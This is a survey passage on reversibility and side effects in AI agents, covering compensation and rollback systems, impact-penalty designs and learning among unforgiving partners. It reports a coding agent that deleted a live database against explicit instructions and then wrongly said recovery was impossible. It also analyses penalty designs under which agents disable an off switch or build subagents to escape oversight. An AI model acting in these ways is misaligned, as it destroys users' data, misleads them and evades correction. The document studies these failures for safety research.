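Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the pattern to teams of language-model agents. A language model writes the compensation for each step, and a separate agent checks the work. They promise that a failed sequence will return the system to its original state, but their travel example falls short of this. In an earlier version, they list the compensation for a flight as cancelling it "with applicable fees", while the hotel's and railway's policies govern the other two bookings. The plan depends on all three companies accepting a cancellation on the terms that applied when the agent booked. If the hotel refuses, the traveller is left with a room he won't use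 and no flight or train.

Chang and Geng also promise that agents working at the same time will produce the same result as if they had worked one after another in some order. Database researchers call this property isolation, and the earlier version said that the system relaxes it. The stronger promise can cover only the agents that SagaLLM coordinates, not the hotel's other customers, who can book at any time.

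Compensation also depends on an accurate memory of what the agent has done, and language models have been unreliable at remembering it. Chang and Geng gave several models from early 2025 a plan for collecting wedding guests and then announced a traffic jam at one o'clock. DeepSeek R1 had the driver set off for the airport at one, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. SagaLLM logs completed actions outside the model so that a new plan can't change the record.

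*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on a log. Its program records every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it, then looks for another tool that can do the job. If that fails too, it compensates for everything the agent has done, starting with actions that depend on other actions. It looks up each compensation in a list supplied by the developer or the toolmaker, and asks a language model to find one if there is no entry. Like SagaLLM, it needs the airline to honour the cancellation. If a compensation fails, the program stops the rollback and reports the error to the user. The log contains only calls made through the program, so it won't show that a colleague has changed the same booking by telephone.

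In one test by Perera and colleagues, an agent books flights for three people and the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two. RAC left no stray bookings in two of three runs, SagaLLM left none in one, and ordinary agents left some every time. When they switched to a stronger language model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but none was dependable, even with simulated airlines that always cooperate.

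Perera and colleagues also gave SagaLLM a scheduling problem in which a machine breaks down permanently, and removed the usual limits on time and computation. It replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped without a solution. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so its developers might dispute the figure. Nothing in the simulation reacted to the cancelling and rebooking. A real supplier might well close the account after the first fifty compensations, ending the relationship on which the next one depends.

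That is a reason to undo as little as possible. RAC undoes everything, while Chang and Geng map the dependencies between steps to find the smallest set affected. Zhai and colleagues consider a user who changes her instructions halfway through a task. They find the earliest action that has lasting effects and conflicts with the new instructions, keep everything before it, and redo the rest. They prove that this takes the least work, provided that going further back always takes more. In simulations it did about as well as starting from scratch and wasted less than a tenth as many steps. Keeping a step also means the agent doesn't have to ask an airline or hotel to reverse it.

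STRATUS, a 2025 system by Chen and colleagues, uses agents to repair faults in cloud computing services. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the system saves a checkpoint before each batch of repairs, keeps a stack of its actions, and has a separate agent reverse them if a measure of severity shows that the batch should not stand. It aims to return to a state no worse than the one before the repair, which is easier to reach than the exact earlier state. But reversing its own actions achieves this only if each reversal works and nobody else, such as an engineer fixing the same fault by hand, has altered the same services in the meantime. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards in agents comes mainly from code repositories and test beds.

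### When no compensation exists

Some actions have no compensation on record, and the systems treat these in opposite ways. RAC assumes that a tool with no recorded compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that a print command has no "unprint", and that raising an error each time would interfere with a lot of harmless work. They acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification. Under it, rollback skips a bank transfer with no recorded compensation, just as it skips a line of printed text.

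POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built themselves, works before the action instead of after it. Someone who knows the domain writes down which tools reverse which others, and how completely. The program then searches this list for a sequence that would undo the proposed action. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensation with a fee scores less, and anything with an outside side effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step,

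score(sequence) = minimum over its steps of score(step),

and the program blocks the action if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

These scores are not probabilities. Suppose three companies must each accept a cancellation, and each independently does so nine times in ten. The weakest step is 0.9, which would pass, but all three accept only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). Kang and colleagues describe the sequence they find as a hypothesis about recovery, not a proof. The program checks it against the state before the action and doesn't simulate the state afterwards or what other people might do before the undo is needed.

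In tests with six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company, POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and company. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the two strongest got worse. On the retailer tasks, five of the six did worse. There POLAR often blocked the tool for returning delivered goods because returns affect the outside world, so a rule meant to keep actions reversible could stop customers from undoing a purchase.

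It is also unclear whether the search for inverses helped. In a separate airline test, Kang and colleagues restricted the program to exact inverses. The airline's list had none, so the program blocked almost everything that changed a record. The score rose by 0.087, against 0.080 for the full system, a difference well within random variation. For weak models that make many mistakes, refusing to act seems to have worked just as well.

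An agent can ask a person about an unlisted action instead of assuming it is harmless or blocking it outright. Waghmare and Sufi's program does this by default, treating unknown tools as irreversible and referring them to a person. This takes the person's time, but she may know that the supplier accepts returns.

Asking doesn't help when no one knows whether the action happened. *UndoBench* (2026), one of the few benchmarks that score recovery separately from task ability, gives the example of a payment service that charges a card and then loses the connection before replying. The agent sees only that its request timed out. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice, and if it assumes the charge went through, the customer may never pay. To find out, it needs an answer from the payment service, which has already failed to reach it once.

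### The Replit database

An agent can also be wrong about whether a way back exists. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. According to reports that month in The Register and Fortune, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback himself, and it worked.

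The earlier data still existed, and Lemkin could restore it. If he had believed the agent when it said he couldn't, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the records by hand. The opposite mistake would be worse, since an agent that wrongly believes it can undo a deletion has less reason to hesitate before deleting something. In either case, the agent's statement is a language model's guess, and whether the data can be restored has to be checked in the backup system itself.

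One remedy is to make the undo independent of the agent's account. *L3M* (2026) describes software that surrounds an agent, saves each file's contents before a tool overwrites them, and keeps a journal of what it saved. The agent doesn't have to remember that the copy exists. The software also marks publishing code to a remote server as irreversible, because others may already have seen the code, and limits which servers the agent may reach.

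Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would automatically keep live databases separate from development databases. Lemkin had his records back, but he was publicly asking how anyone could use the product for a live business.

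## Side-effect penalties when other agents act

An agent that has to pay for the changes it makes will leave fewer of them to undo. That is the idea behind side-effect penalties, and Krakovna and colleagues put it in a general form. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β · d(current state; baseline state),

where the *baseline* is a state that the designer picks for comparison, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β sets how much a deviation costs. With a sensible β, an agent will walk round the vase but still make the omelette.

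The designer has to choose both the baseline and the measure. When other agents share the world, some obvious choices give the agent a reason to interfere with the others.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the *starting state*, the situation when the agent began work. This works if only the agent changes things. Otherwise the penalty also covers changes other people make, and the agent can avoid that part of it by stopping them. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior *interference*.

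The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. That state includes the effects of other people's actions, so the agent isn't penalized for them. But the agent may gain from *offsetting*, which means collecting the reward for a task and then undoing the result to return the world to the baseline.

*Stepwise inaction* compares the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. However, this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls off the end, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing on its latest step. To catch such cases, designers add *inaction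 rollouts*, which simulate the future from both the actual state and the state after inaction, with the agent doing nothing from then on, and compare the two futures.

"Doing nothing" here means whatever would happen if someone switched the agent off for that step. This can be an odd standard. An agent driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

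### Measuring the deviation

Write s for the current state and b for the baseline. The *unreachability* measure is

d = 1 − R(s; b),

where R is reachability, as defined for the traveller at the gate. An agent that can't get back to the baseline at all pays the maximum of 1. It pays that whether it has broken one vase or a hundred, so after the first it has no reason to spare the others.

*Relative reachability* takes every state x into account, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

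d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Each further broken vase puts more states out of reach and so costs more.

*Attainable utility* replaces the states with a list of n goals:

d = (1/n) · Σ |Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s)|,

where Vᵢ(s) is the most reward the agent could expect from s if it pursued goal i. As written, this version penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, while relative reachability penalizes only losses. Designers can switch either measure to the other convention.

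Alexander Turner and colleagues built a method called *attainable utility preservation* on this measure. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give its penalty for taking action a in state s as

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀),

where a₀ is doing nothing and Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total that goal i could yield after action a. The division keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward. They point out that somebody has to work out the best policy for every goal on the list, that there is no principled way to set the penalty's weight, and that the method guarantees nothing about how often harm occurs. Their own method uses scores from a group of overseers instead, and adjusts the weight as harm does or doesn't happen.

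Penalizing an agent for becoming able to achieve more of its goals is awkward when its way back depends on others, because it also penalizes the agent for winning their cooperation. A traveller who befriends a hostile gatekeeper, for example, can achieve more of his goals than if he had done nothing, so he incurs a penalty.

The measures are also based on what the agent itself could do. By contrast, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) counts a side effect as reversible if the agent or anyone else can reverse it. For example, if a robot marks a wall, someone else may need to repaint it. Reachability measures treat that painter, like the gatekeeper, as part of the environment.

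### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in small grid worlds, each designed to expose one fault. Their agents learned by trial and error but had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which is a strong assumption when the outcome depends on a person.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there just as fast without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the sushi off the belt, because nobody can get the dish back once the customer has eaten it. Unreachability didn't, but only because the agent could never restore the starting state and so received the maximum penalty whatever it did. With either inaction baseline, the agent left the sushi on the belt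 under every measure.

In the vase world, a belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and in that case the vase breaks. An agent that rescues the vase is therefore penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. Many of the agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

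In the box world, a box blocks the agent's way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it aside to where the agent can still move it. Neither route lets the agent restore the starting state exactly, so under unreachability both receive the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short one.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
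|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Fails on the box | Fails on the box, and on the vase if discounted | Fails on the box |
| Relative reachability | Fails on the sushi | Fails on the vase, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | Passes all three |
| Attainable utility | Fails on the sushi | Fails on the vase, with mixed results when counting only losses | Passes all three |

The exception in the middle of the table works because taking a vase off a belt is reversible. A measure that ignores delay and counts only losses does not penalize removing the vase, so the agent has nothing to offset.

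A fourth world had an off switch that would stop the agent before it reached its goal unless the agent disabled it first. Under the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing abilities disabled the switch, while those also penalized for gaining abilities left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains also makes an agent worse at bringing about changes people want. They had no results for stepwise inaction in this world because their method of computing rollouts worked only in deterministic worlds.

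### Future tasks

Two years later, the group (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) started from the reason side effects matter, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the agent an extra reward for how well it could perform an unknown next task. In this version, the next task is to reach some state, with every state equally likely to be the target. If the only possible next task were to return to the start, this would be the ordinary reward for reversibility.

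By itself the extra reward encourages interference. Food that somebody has eaten can't feature in a later task, so the agent does better by taking it away from them. The remedy is a *baseline policy*, a default course of action such as doing nothing. The designer imagines a reference agent that has followed this policy from the beginning. If the real agent needs N steps to finish the next task and the reference agent needs N′, the task is worth

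E[g^max(N, N′)],

where g is the discount factor. The slower of the two sets the value, so the agent earns nothing for keeping alive a task that would have become impossible by default.

In the 2020 paper, an interference incentive exists if some other policy earns more of this extra reward than the baseline policy does when the reward for the current task is set to zero. No such incentive exists when nothing depends on chance. The larger of N and N′ is always at least N′, so no policy can earn more than g^N′ on any task. The baseline policy earns exactly g^N′, because an agent that follows it is always in the same state as the reference agent.

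The argument fails when outcomes depend on chance, because the agent and its reference can have different luck. Suppose the gatekeeper has a one in ten chance of quitting tonight, and the next task is to get through the gate. If the traveller leaves him alone, he stays with probability 0.9 in each of the real and reference worlds, independently. Ignoring delay, the task is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the traveller locks him in the lodge, it is worth 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the traveller scores higher by interfering.

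Krakovna and colleagues would like to compare the two worlds with the same random outcomes in each. A gatekeeper who was going to quit would then quit in both, and the task would be worth 0.9 whether or not the traveller locked him in. In a simulator, this means reusing the random seed. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator, and nobody can rerun a real evening to see whether the gatekeeper would have quit.

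In tests without randomness, the method did well. On the sushi belt, the agent with a baseline policy never interfered, while the one without it always did. The method also worked on the box task and on a puzzle in which the agent collects coins among movable boxes. The plain reward for reversibility was useless in that puzzle because picking up a coin is already irreversible, so further irreversible actions lost the agent no more reward. A neural-network version of the method, which needs less memory, was less reliable. On the two-coin puzzle it caused about 0.5 side effects per episode, compared with 2 for an agent with no extra reward.

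### A gatekeeper about to leave for good

Suppose the traveller has gone into town on an errand, and the gatekeeper will retire at dusk. Nobody will replace him, so after that people can leave through the gate but not come back in. The traveller knows this, and his penalty uses relative reachability. The table shows what he has reason to do under each baseline.

| Baseline | State for comparison after dusk | Reason to detain the gatekeeper? | Reason to get home by dusk? |
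|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Traveller at home, gatekeeper at his post | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Traveller at home, gatekeeper gone | Only if the traveller wants to stay out late | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Traveller in town, gatekeeper gone | No | No |

With the starting-state baseline, the traveller is penalized even if he gets home before the gatekeeper leaves. Once the gatekeeper has gone, the traveller can never again go out and come back, and he is penalized for that loss although he didn't cause it. He can avoid this penalty by locking the gatekeeper in.

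Stepwise inaction removes this motive. If the traveller does nothing at any point in the afternoon, the gatekeeper leaves as planned, so detaining the gatekeeper avoids no penalty. But doing nothing also leaves the traveller shut out, so being shut out becomes the default and he receives no penalty for letting it happen. Rollouts would have penalized him when he set out in the morning, if the model predicted the gatekeeper's retirement. Going home in the afternoon would not remove that earlier penalty.

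The 2020 paper illustrates the same problem with a door. An agent opens its front door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and after that it has no reason to shut it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline policy from the start. For the traveller, this means comparing his position with where he would be if he had stayed at home all day, which gives him a reason to return.

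Their proof doesn't protect the gatekeeper, though, even in a world without chance. It sets the task reward to zero and shows that the agent can't then do better than the default. A traveller in town on an errand has already left the default. If the errand is worth staying out for, he can avoid the penalty by keeping the gatekeeper at his post overnight, and that may suit him better than going home. So although the baseline removes the motive to interfere with changes that would have brought him no penalty had he stayed in, he still has a motive to make other people bear the risks of his trip.

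Going home before dusk is offsetting, since it undoes the morning's walk. Putting the rescued vase back on the belt is also offsetting, but it is unwanted. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to separate wanted offsetting from unwanted. If the designer rewards the agent for every moment the vase is intact, rather than for lifting it off the belt, the agent loses reward by putting it back. She could likewise reward the traveller for having bread on the table at home rather than for buying it in town.

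### The subagent objection

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can escape these penalties by building another agent. In his example, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on how quickly it could itself reach a red button, which is eight steps away at the start. The direct route to the blue button passes too close to the red one, so the robot has to take a winding corridor of 28 turns to avoid the penalty. But it could build a second robot and send that by the direct route, which takes nine turns. The first robot stays eight steps from the red button and incurs no penalty. This is worthwhile if building the second robot takes fewer than 19 turns.

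The penalty is even easier to avoid under stepwise inaction. The first robot programs the second to wait for two turns and then act freely. When the first robot switches the second one on, nothing that the first could achieve changes at that moment. The first robot then does nothing forever, which matches the baseline exactly, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does. Inaction rollouts add only the restriction that the second robot must preserve the first one's measured abilities.

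Armstrong argues that these penalties depend on what the agent could do in future, so an agent can reduce them by restricting its own future actions. In his extreme case, the original robot is sealed inside a much more powerful one, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise.

That case matters for any return that depends on a helper. A traveller might score well on reachability because a deputy has promised to open the gate on request. If the traveller never asks, nobody finds out whether the deputy would have opened it, and meanwhile the deputy can run the town as he likes.

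There are several replies to this loophole, but none is complete. One, which Armstrong notes, is that an agent using it has to give up some control. If the second robot obeys the first, its abilities effectively belong to the first, and the penalty rises. But an agent whose only goal is to get the blue button pressed may have no reason to keep that control.

The loophole is also narrower for penalties on lost abilities. Suppose the first robot has to give the second its only pair of legs. It can then no longer reach the red button, and under the inaction baseline it is penalized for that. Armstrong concludes that subagents don't defeat this kind of penalty. This favors relative reachability, since a rule requiring a way back is mostly about lost options. But his conclusion holds only for the inaction baseline, which is the one that leads agents to put vases back on belts.

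A designer could use a long and varied list of goals, so that a subagent would have trouble keeping the agent's prospects for all of them unchanged. Armstrong answers that a clever subagent can satisfy many constraints at once, and that it only has to make the penalty smaller than it would be if the agent did the job itself.

The penalty could instead count the subagent's abilities along with the agent's own. That requires a way to recognize a subagent, and Armstrong doubts one exists. A robot with a fixed program can't turn aside any more than a rolling boulder can, so it is hard to say what either "could" have done. Counting everyone's abilities would avoid the need to recognize subagents, but it would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

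### Counting other people's prospects

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. Nothing in them makes the gatekeeper's wish to retire count. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other agents' prospects into the reward directly. When the agent finishes its task, it receives

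α₁ · own reward + g · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(final state).

Each V is a guess at how much reward somebody else can expect from the state the agent leaves behind, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is right. The weights α₁ and α₂, called caring coefficients, set how much the agent cares about itself and about others.

The idea was tested in a workshop where two agents each have to make a box and both need the only key to the factory. In one version, the agents work at the same time, and the caring agent adds α₂ times the other agent's reward to its own.

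| α₂ | What the caring agent does | Its reward | The other's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Makes its box, then returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. Returning the key lowers the caring agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Going second lowers the caring agent's reward by 8 and raises the other's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if the agent values the other above itself. A gatekeeper with this kind of reward would get up and open the gate even if he cared very little about the traveller, provided that doing so barely lowered his own reward.

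Caring about one agent can mean interfering with another. In a second example, an agent loses 20 whenever somebody walks through its garden. If the caring agent gives that loss a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, and a third agent that had been using the garden as a short cut has to go the long way round.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their approach. They don't say where the estimates of other people's prospects should come from, or how to compare one person's reward with another's. Under some rewards, the agent may avoid ever finishing its task in order to postpone the penalty for harm it has done. The other agents also follow fixed policies, so a gatekeeper in this model never becomes less willing to cooperate because of how the agent has treated it.

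A newer experiment, in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), tests a side-effect penalty on an agent with no concern for others. It is based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal, and smashing a vat is irreversible. In one map, a person is trapped in a vat on the direct route. An agent with only the task reward smashed the vat in passing and freed the person 98.7 per cent of the time. Adding a stepwise-inaction penalty reduced rescues to 0.3 per cent. The person stays in the vat by default, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving him there.

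Adding a term for empathy brought the rescue rate back to 99.8 per cent. The agent can fall into a vat itself, and it uses what it has learned about being stuck to judge the other's position. This works when the other wants what the agent would want in his place. It would help a traveller less in understanding a gatekeeper who is looking forward to retirement, because the traveller may not share that wish.

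The result also bears on which agents make good helpers. A machine gatekeeper with its own side-effect penalty may leave the traveller outside if opening the gate would wear out a lock that nobody can replace.

### Sharing out the blame

Some side effects arise only from the combined actions of several agents. One robot carrying a large shelf down a narrow corridor doesn't block anyone, but several at once leave no room for people. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a central program that has access to the joint penalty for such a situation and divides it among the robots.

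Write P for the joint penalty, P_max for the largest possible one, and Pᵢ for the lowest that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls, such as the size of its own shelf. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, each robot gets a score

bᵢ = ½ · [P_max + (P − Pᵢ)],

and its share of the penalty is P · bᵢ / Σb.

In the example of the gate with two locks, suppose a locked-out traveller means a joint penalty of 6, which is also the maximum. One keeper has turned his key and the other refuses. The refuser could have brought the penalty to 0, so his score is ½ · (6 + 6) = 6. The keeper who turned his key could have done nothing more, so his score is ½ · (6 + 0) = 3. The refuser is therefore assigned 4 of the 6 and the willing keeper 2. If both refuse, neither could have let the traveller in alone, and each is assigned 3. Both keepers therefore have a reason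 to turn their keys, but a keeper who does all he can still receives a third of the penalty when the other refuses.

After the program divides the penalty, each robot plans again on its own, putting its assigned task first. If it can't do the task well without blocking the corridor, it will block it. In three simulated settings (an underwater survey, a kitchen and a warehouse), the method produced lower penalties than the alternatives, although only half the robots changed their plans. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran two real wheeled robots on a floor plan that made some side effects unavoidable. With the method, 10 per cent of the situations the robots met were harmful, compared with 40 per cent with no correction. A version of the considerate reward, which they had adapted for robots acting at the same time, did worse, at 47 per cent. They explain that each robot planned with a reduced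 penalty and so did less to avoid side effects.

The method needs a central program with a predefined measure of harm, and robots that accept the penalties, so it suits one company's warehouse better than a traveller and a gatekeeper who are under no shared authority. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) also scales each agent's penalty by a score for its responsibility, and derives the smallest penalty that keeps harm within a chosen limit.

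Most of this evidence comes from grid worlds. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents when evaluating finished models. ToolEmu, for example, replaces the agent's real tools with a language model that imitates them, so researchers can see risky actions without anyone being hurt. The 2026 paper studies training instead, and none of its trained versions learned to ask which contact was meant when a new task left this unclear.

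## Exploring among agents who may not forgive

Side-effect penalties need some prediction of how other agents will behave. An agent that can't predict this has to learn it by trying things out, and a trial can be irreversible even if the agent physically undoes everything it did. Suppose the traveller doesn't know whether the gatekeeper expects a tip. He holds out a coin, sees the gatekeeper frown and puts it back in his pocket. The coin is back where it was, but if the gatekeeper took it for a bribe, he may be cold to the traveller for the rest of his career. Another gatekeeper might be just as offended to get no tip.

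An explorer that takes only actions it can return from, like Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, would treat offering the coin as safe unless its states included the gatekeeper's memory. If they did, a rule requiring an exact return would stop it from doing anything in front of a witness.

### Environments that forgive

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, avoid this problem by doing without states. Their environment can respond to everything the agent has done. They ask whether the agent can still earn as much reward, not whether it can get back to where it was.

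An environment is *recoverable* if, after any finite sequence of actions, some policy can still attain the best long-run average reward. Because the average is taken over an infinite future, a finite loss doesn't lower it. The environment is therefore still recoverable if a gatekeeper refuses to cooperate for ten years and then relents, but it may not be if the gatekeeper never relents.

A *value-stable* environment also lets the agent recover quickly. Suppose one agent makes k poor moves and then learns how the environment works, while another plays perfectly from the start. From then on, the first agent must be able to earn as much reward as the second, minus a total loss that grows more slowly than k. A loss of about √k would be acceptable, so an agent that made 10,000 poor moves could lose about 100 moves' worth of reward, but a loss of k/2 would be too large. The chance of falling further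 behind must also shrink at a rate that doesn't depend on what happened earlier.

Ryabko and Hutter proved a theorem about each condition. In both, the agent knows only that its environment is on a list, which may be infinite. If every environment on the list is value-stable, a single policy attains the best long-run average in all of them. If they are only recoverable, a single policy can still get as close as desired to the best average infinitely many times, but its average may fall far below that in between. Under the second guarantee, a traveller will always have another good period ahead, but he might spend most of his life outside the gate.

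The policy in the first theorem alternates between acting on its current best guess about the environment and testing other guesses that would allow higher reward if true. Value-stability lets the agent recover from each test with a loss that is small compared with the time already elapsed.

Ryabko and Hutter show what goes wrong without it. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a doubtful action gives 0 at first. In one possible world, the doubtful action's reward stays at 0. In each of the others, it rises to 2 once the agent has taken the doubtful action more times in a row than it has taken the safe action in total. Each of these other worlds also has a waiting period before the reward can rise, and there is a world for every possible length of wait. The agent can always recover, but it may lose as much as k in reward by doing so.

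An agent that wants to do well in all these worlds has to keep testing the doubtful action, and each test has to last longer than all its safe play so far. If the action is worthless, the agent's average is at most 1/2 at the end of each test, when it could have been 1. If the agent stops testing, it does badly in some world where a longer test would have raised its average. So no policy does as well as possible in every one of these worlds. People can create the same problem if they trust someone only after he has been loyal for longer than he was ever disloyal.

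### A first move that cannot be taken back

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives a small example of a partner who never forgives. Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, choosing their actions at the same time. Alice has two actions and Bob has three. The table gives Alice's payoff in each round.

| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
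|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Alice knows these numbers but not which of two possible Bobs she is facing. One plays b1 as long as she plays a1, but switches to b3 forever if she ever plays a2. The other plays b2 as long as she plays a2, but switches to b3 forever if she ever plays a1. Both follow a *grim-trigger* strategy, which punishes a single wrong move for the rest of the game. In the gate example, b3 is grudging, minimal service, which one gatekeeper gives forever after being tipped once and the other gives forever after not being tipped once.

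If Alice knew which Bob she had, she would average 2. Suppose she doesn't know, and she plays a1 first with probability q and then sticks to her choice. She averages 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q against the first Bob and 2 − q against the second. The two averages add up to 3, so she can't raise one without lowering the other. Her best guarantee is 3/2 against each, which she gets by tossing a fair coin. She learns which Bob she has after one round, because one opens with b1 and the other with b2, but by then she has already made the choice that matters.

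The usual way of scoring learners does not count this loss. *Regret* is the gap between what a learner earned and what it could have earned with some fixed strategy. *External regret* calculates this gap as if the partner would have made the same moves either way. Suppose Alice opens with a1 against the Bob who wanted a2. He then plays b3 forever. Both her actions earn 1 against b3, so her average external regret tends to zero, which by this measure means she has learned to play perfectly.

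Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced *policy regret* to correct this. It compares the learner's result with what it would have got by following the other strategy from the start, with the opponent reacting to that strategy instead. Loftin and Oliehoek's *adaptive regret* applies the same idea to an endless game:

adaptive regret = max over e of V(e, Bob) − V(Alice, Bob),

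where e ranges over a set of fixed strategies, and V is the long-run average payoff when Bob responds to the strategy he actually faces. Alice's adaptive regret is 1 if she guesses wrong and 1/2 on average if she tosses a coin.

No learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that responds only to the learner's first move. Let p be the probability that the learner opens with some action y. The opponent assigns a loss of 1 in every later round if the learner opened with y, and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is about pT, and nothing it does after the first round changes this, yet its external regret is zero.

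Agents that minimize the wrong measure can also learn to abandon cooperation that benefits them. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, consider two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gains in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. If each starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, both earn 0.6 per round. External regret compares this with the 1.0 a player would get by defecting against a partner who kept cooperating regardless. Players who keep external regret low end up defecting and earn 0.2.

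### How unforgiving partners are in practice

Loftin and Oliehoek admit that grim-trigger strategies may seem unrealistic among agents who want to cooperate. But they think it is reasonable to expect a partner to fall back on a safe but mediocre strategy if Alice doesn't behave as he expected at the start.

Experiments with language models suggest that partners are often slow to forgive. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) notes that trust is hard to restore after a betrayal, among people as well as language models. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents with a neutral persona retaliated harshly when they couldn't exchange messages. After both sides had defected, these agents had a 9 per cent chance of returning to cooperation, compared with 22 per cent when they could send messages.

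The explanation there is that an agent can safely forgive a defection only if it can tell an honest mistake from deliberate exploitation, and messages help it do so. Exploration is a third possibility. The explorer acted deliberately, so it can't honestly call the defection a mistake, but it wasn't trying to exploit anyone either. It would probably do better to announce the experiment beforehand than to explain it afterwards.

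Some agents forgive quickly. In one scripted test in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an opponent betrayed a language-model agent by raising its quantity to 5.625, and the agent retaliated by choosing 5.0. In the next round the opponent cut its quantity to 2.5 as an apology, and the agent went straight back to the cooperative level of 3.75. The opponent had to give something up to apologize, and a single run can't show how often such an apology would work.

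### Forgiveness without a deadline

Even if every possible Bob would eventually forgive Alice, her safety depends on how long he takes.

Bob is *flexible* if Alice can evaluate any of her fixed strategies in a trial whose length doesn't depend on the past. More exactly, after s rounds of following a strategy, her average payoff must be within c/s^r of its long-run value in expectation, for some constants c and r > 1/4 that are the same after every history. If she needs 100 rounds to judge a strategy at the start of the game, 100 rounds are also enough after years of mistakes. An existing method, the strategic experts algorithm, guarantees no adaptive regret against a flexible Bob.

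Bob is *open-ended* if the long-run payoff of each fixed strategy is the same after every history. Past mistakes therefore do no permanent damage, but the definition doesn't limit how long the damage can last. Every flexible partner is open-ended, while a grim-trigger partner is neither flexible nor open-ended.

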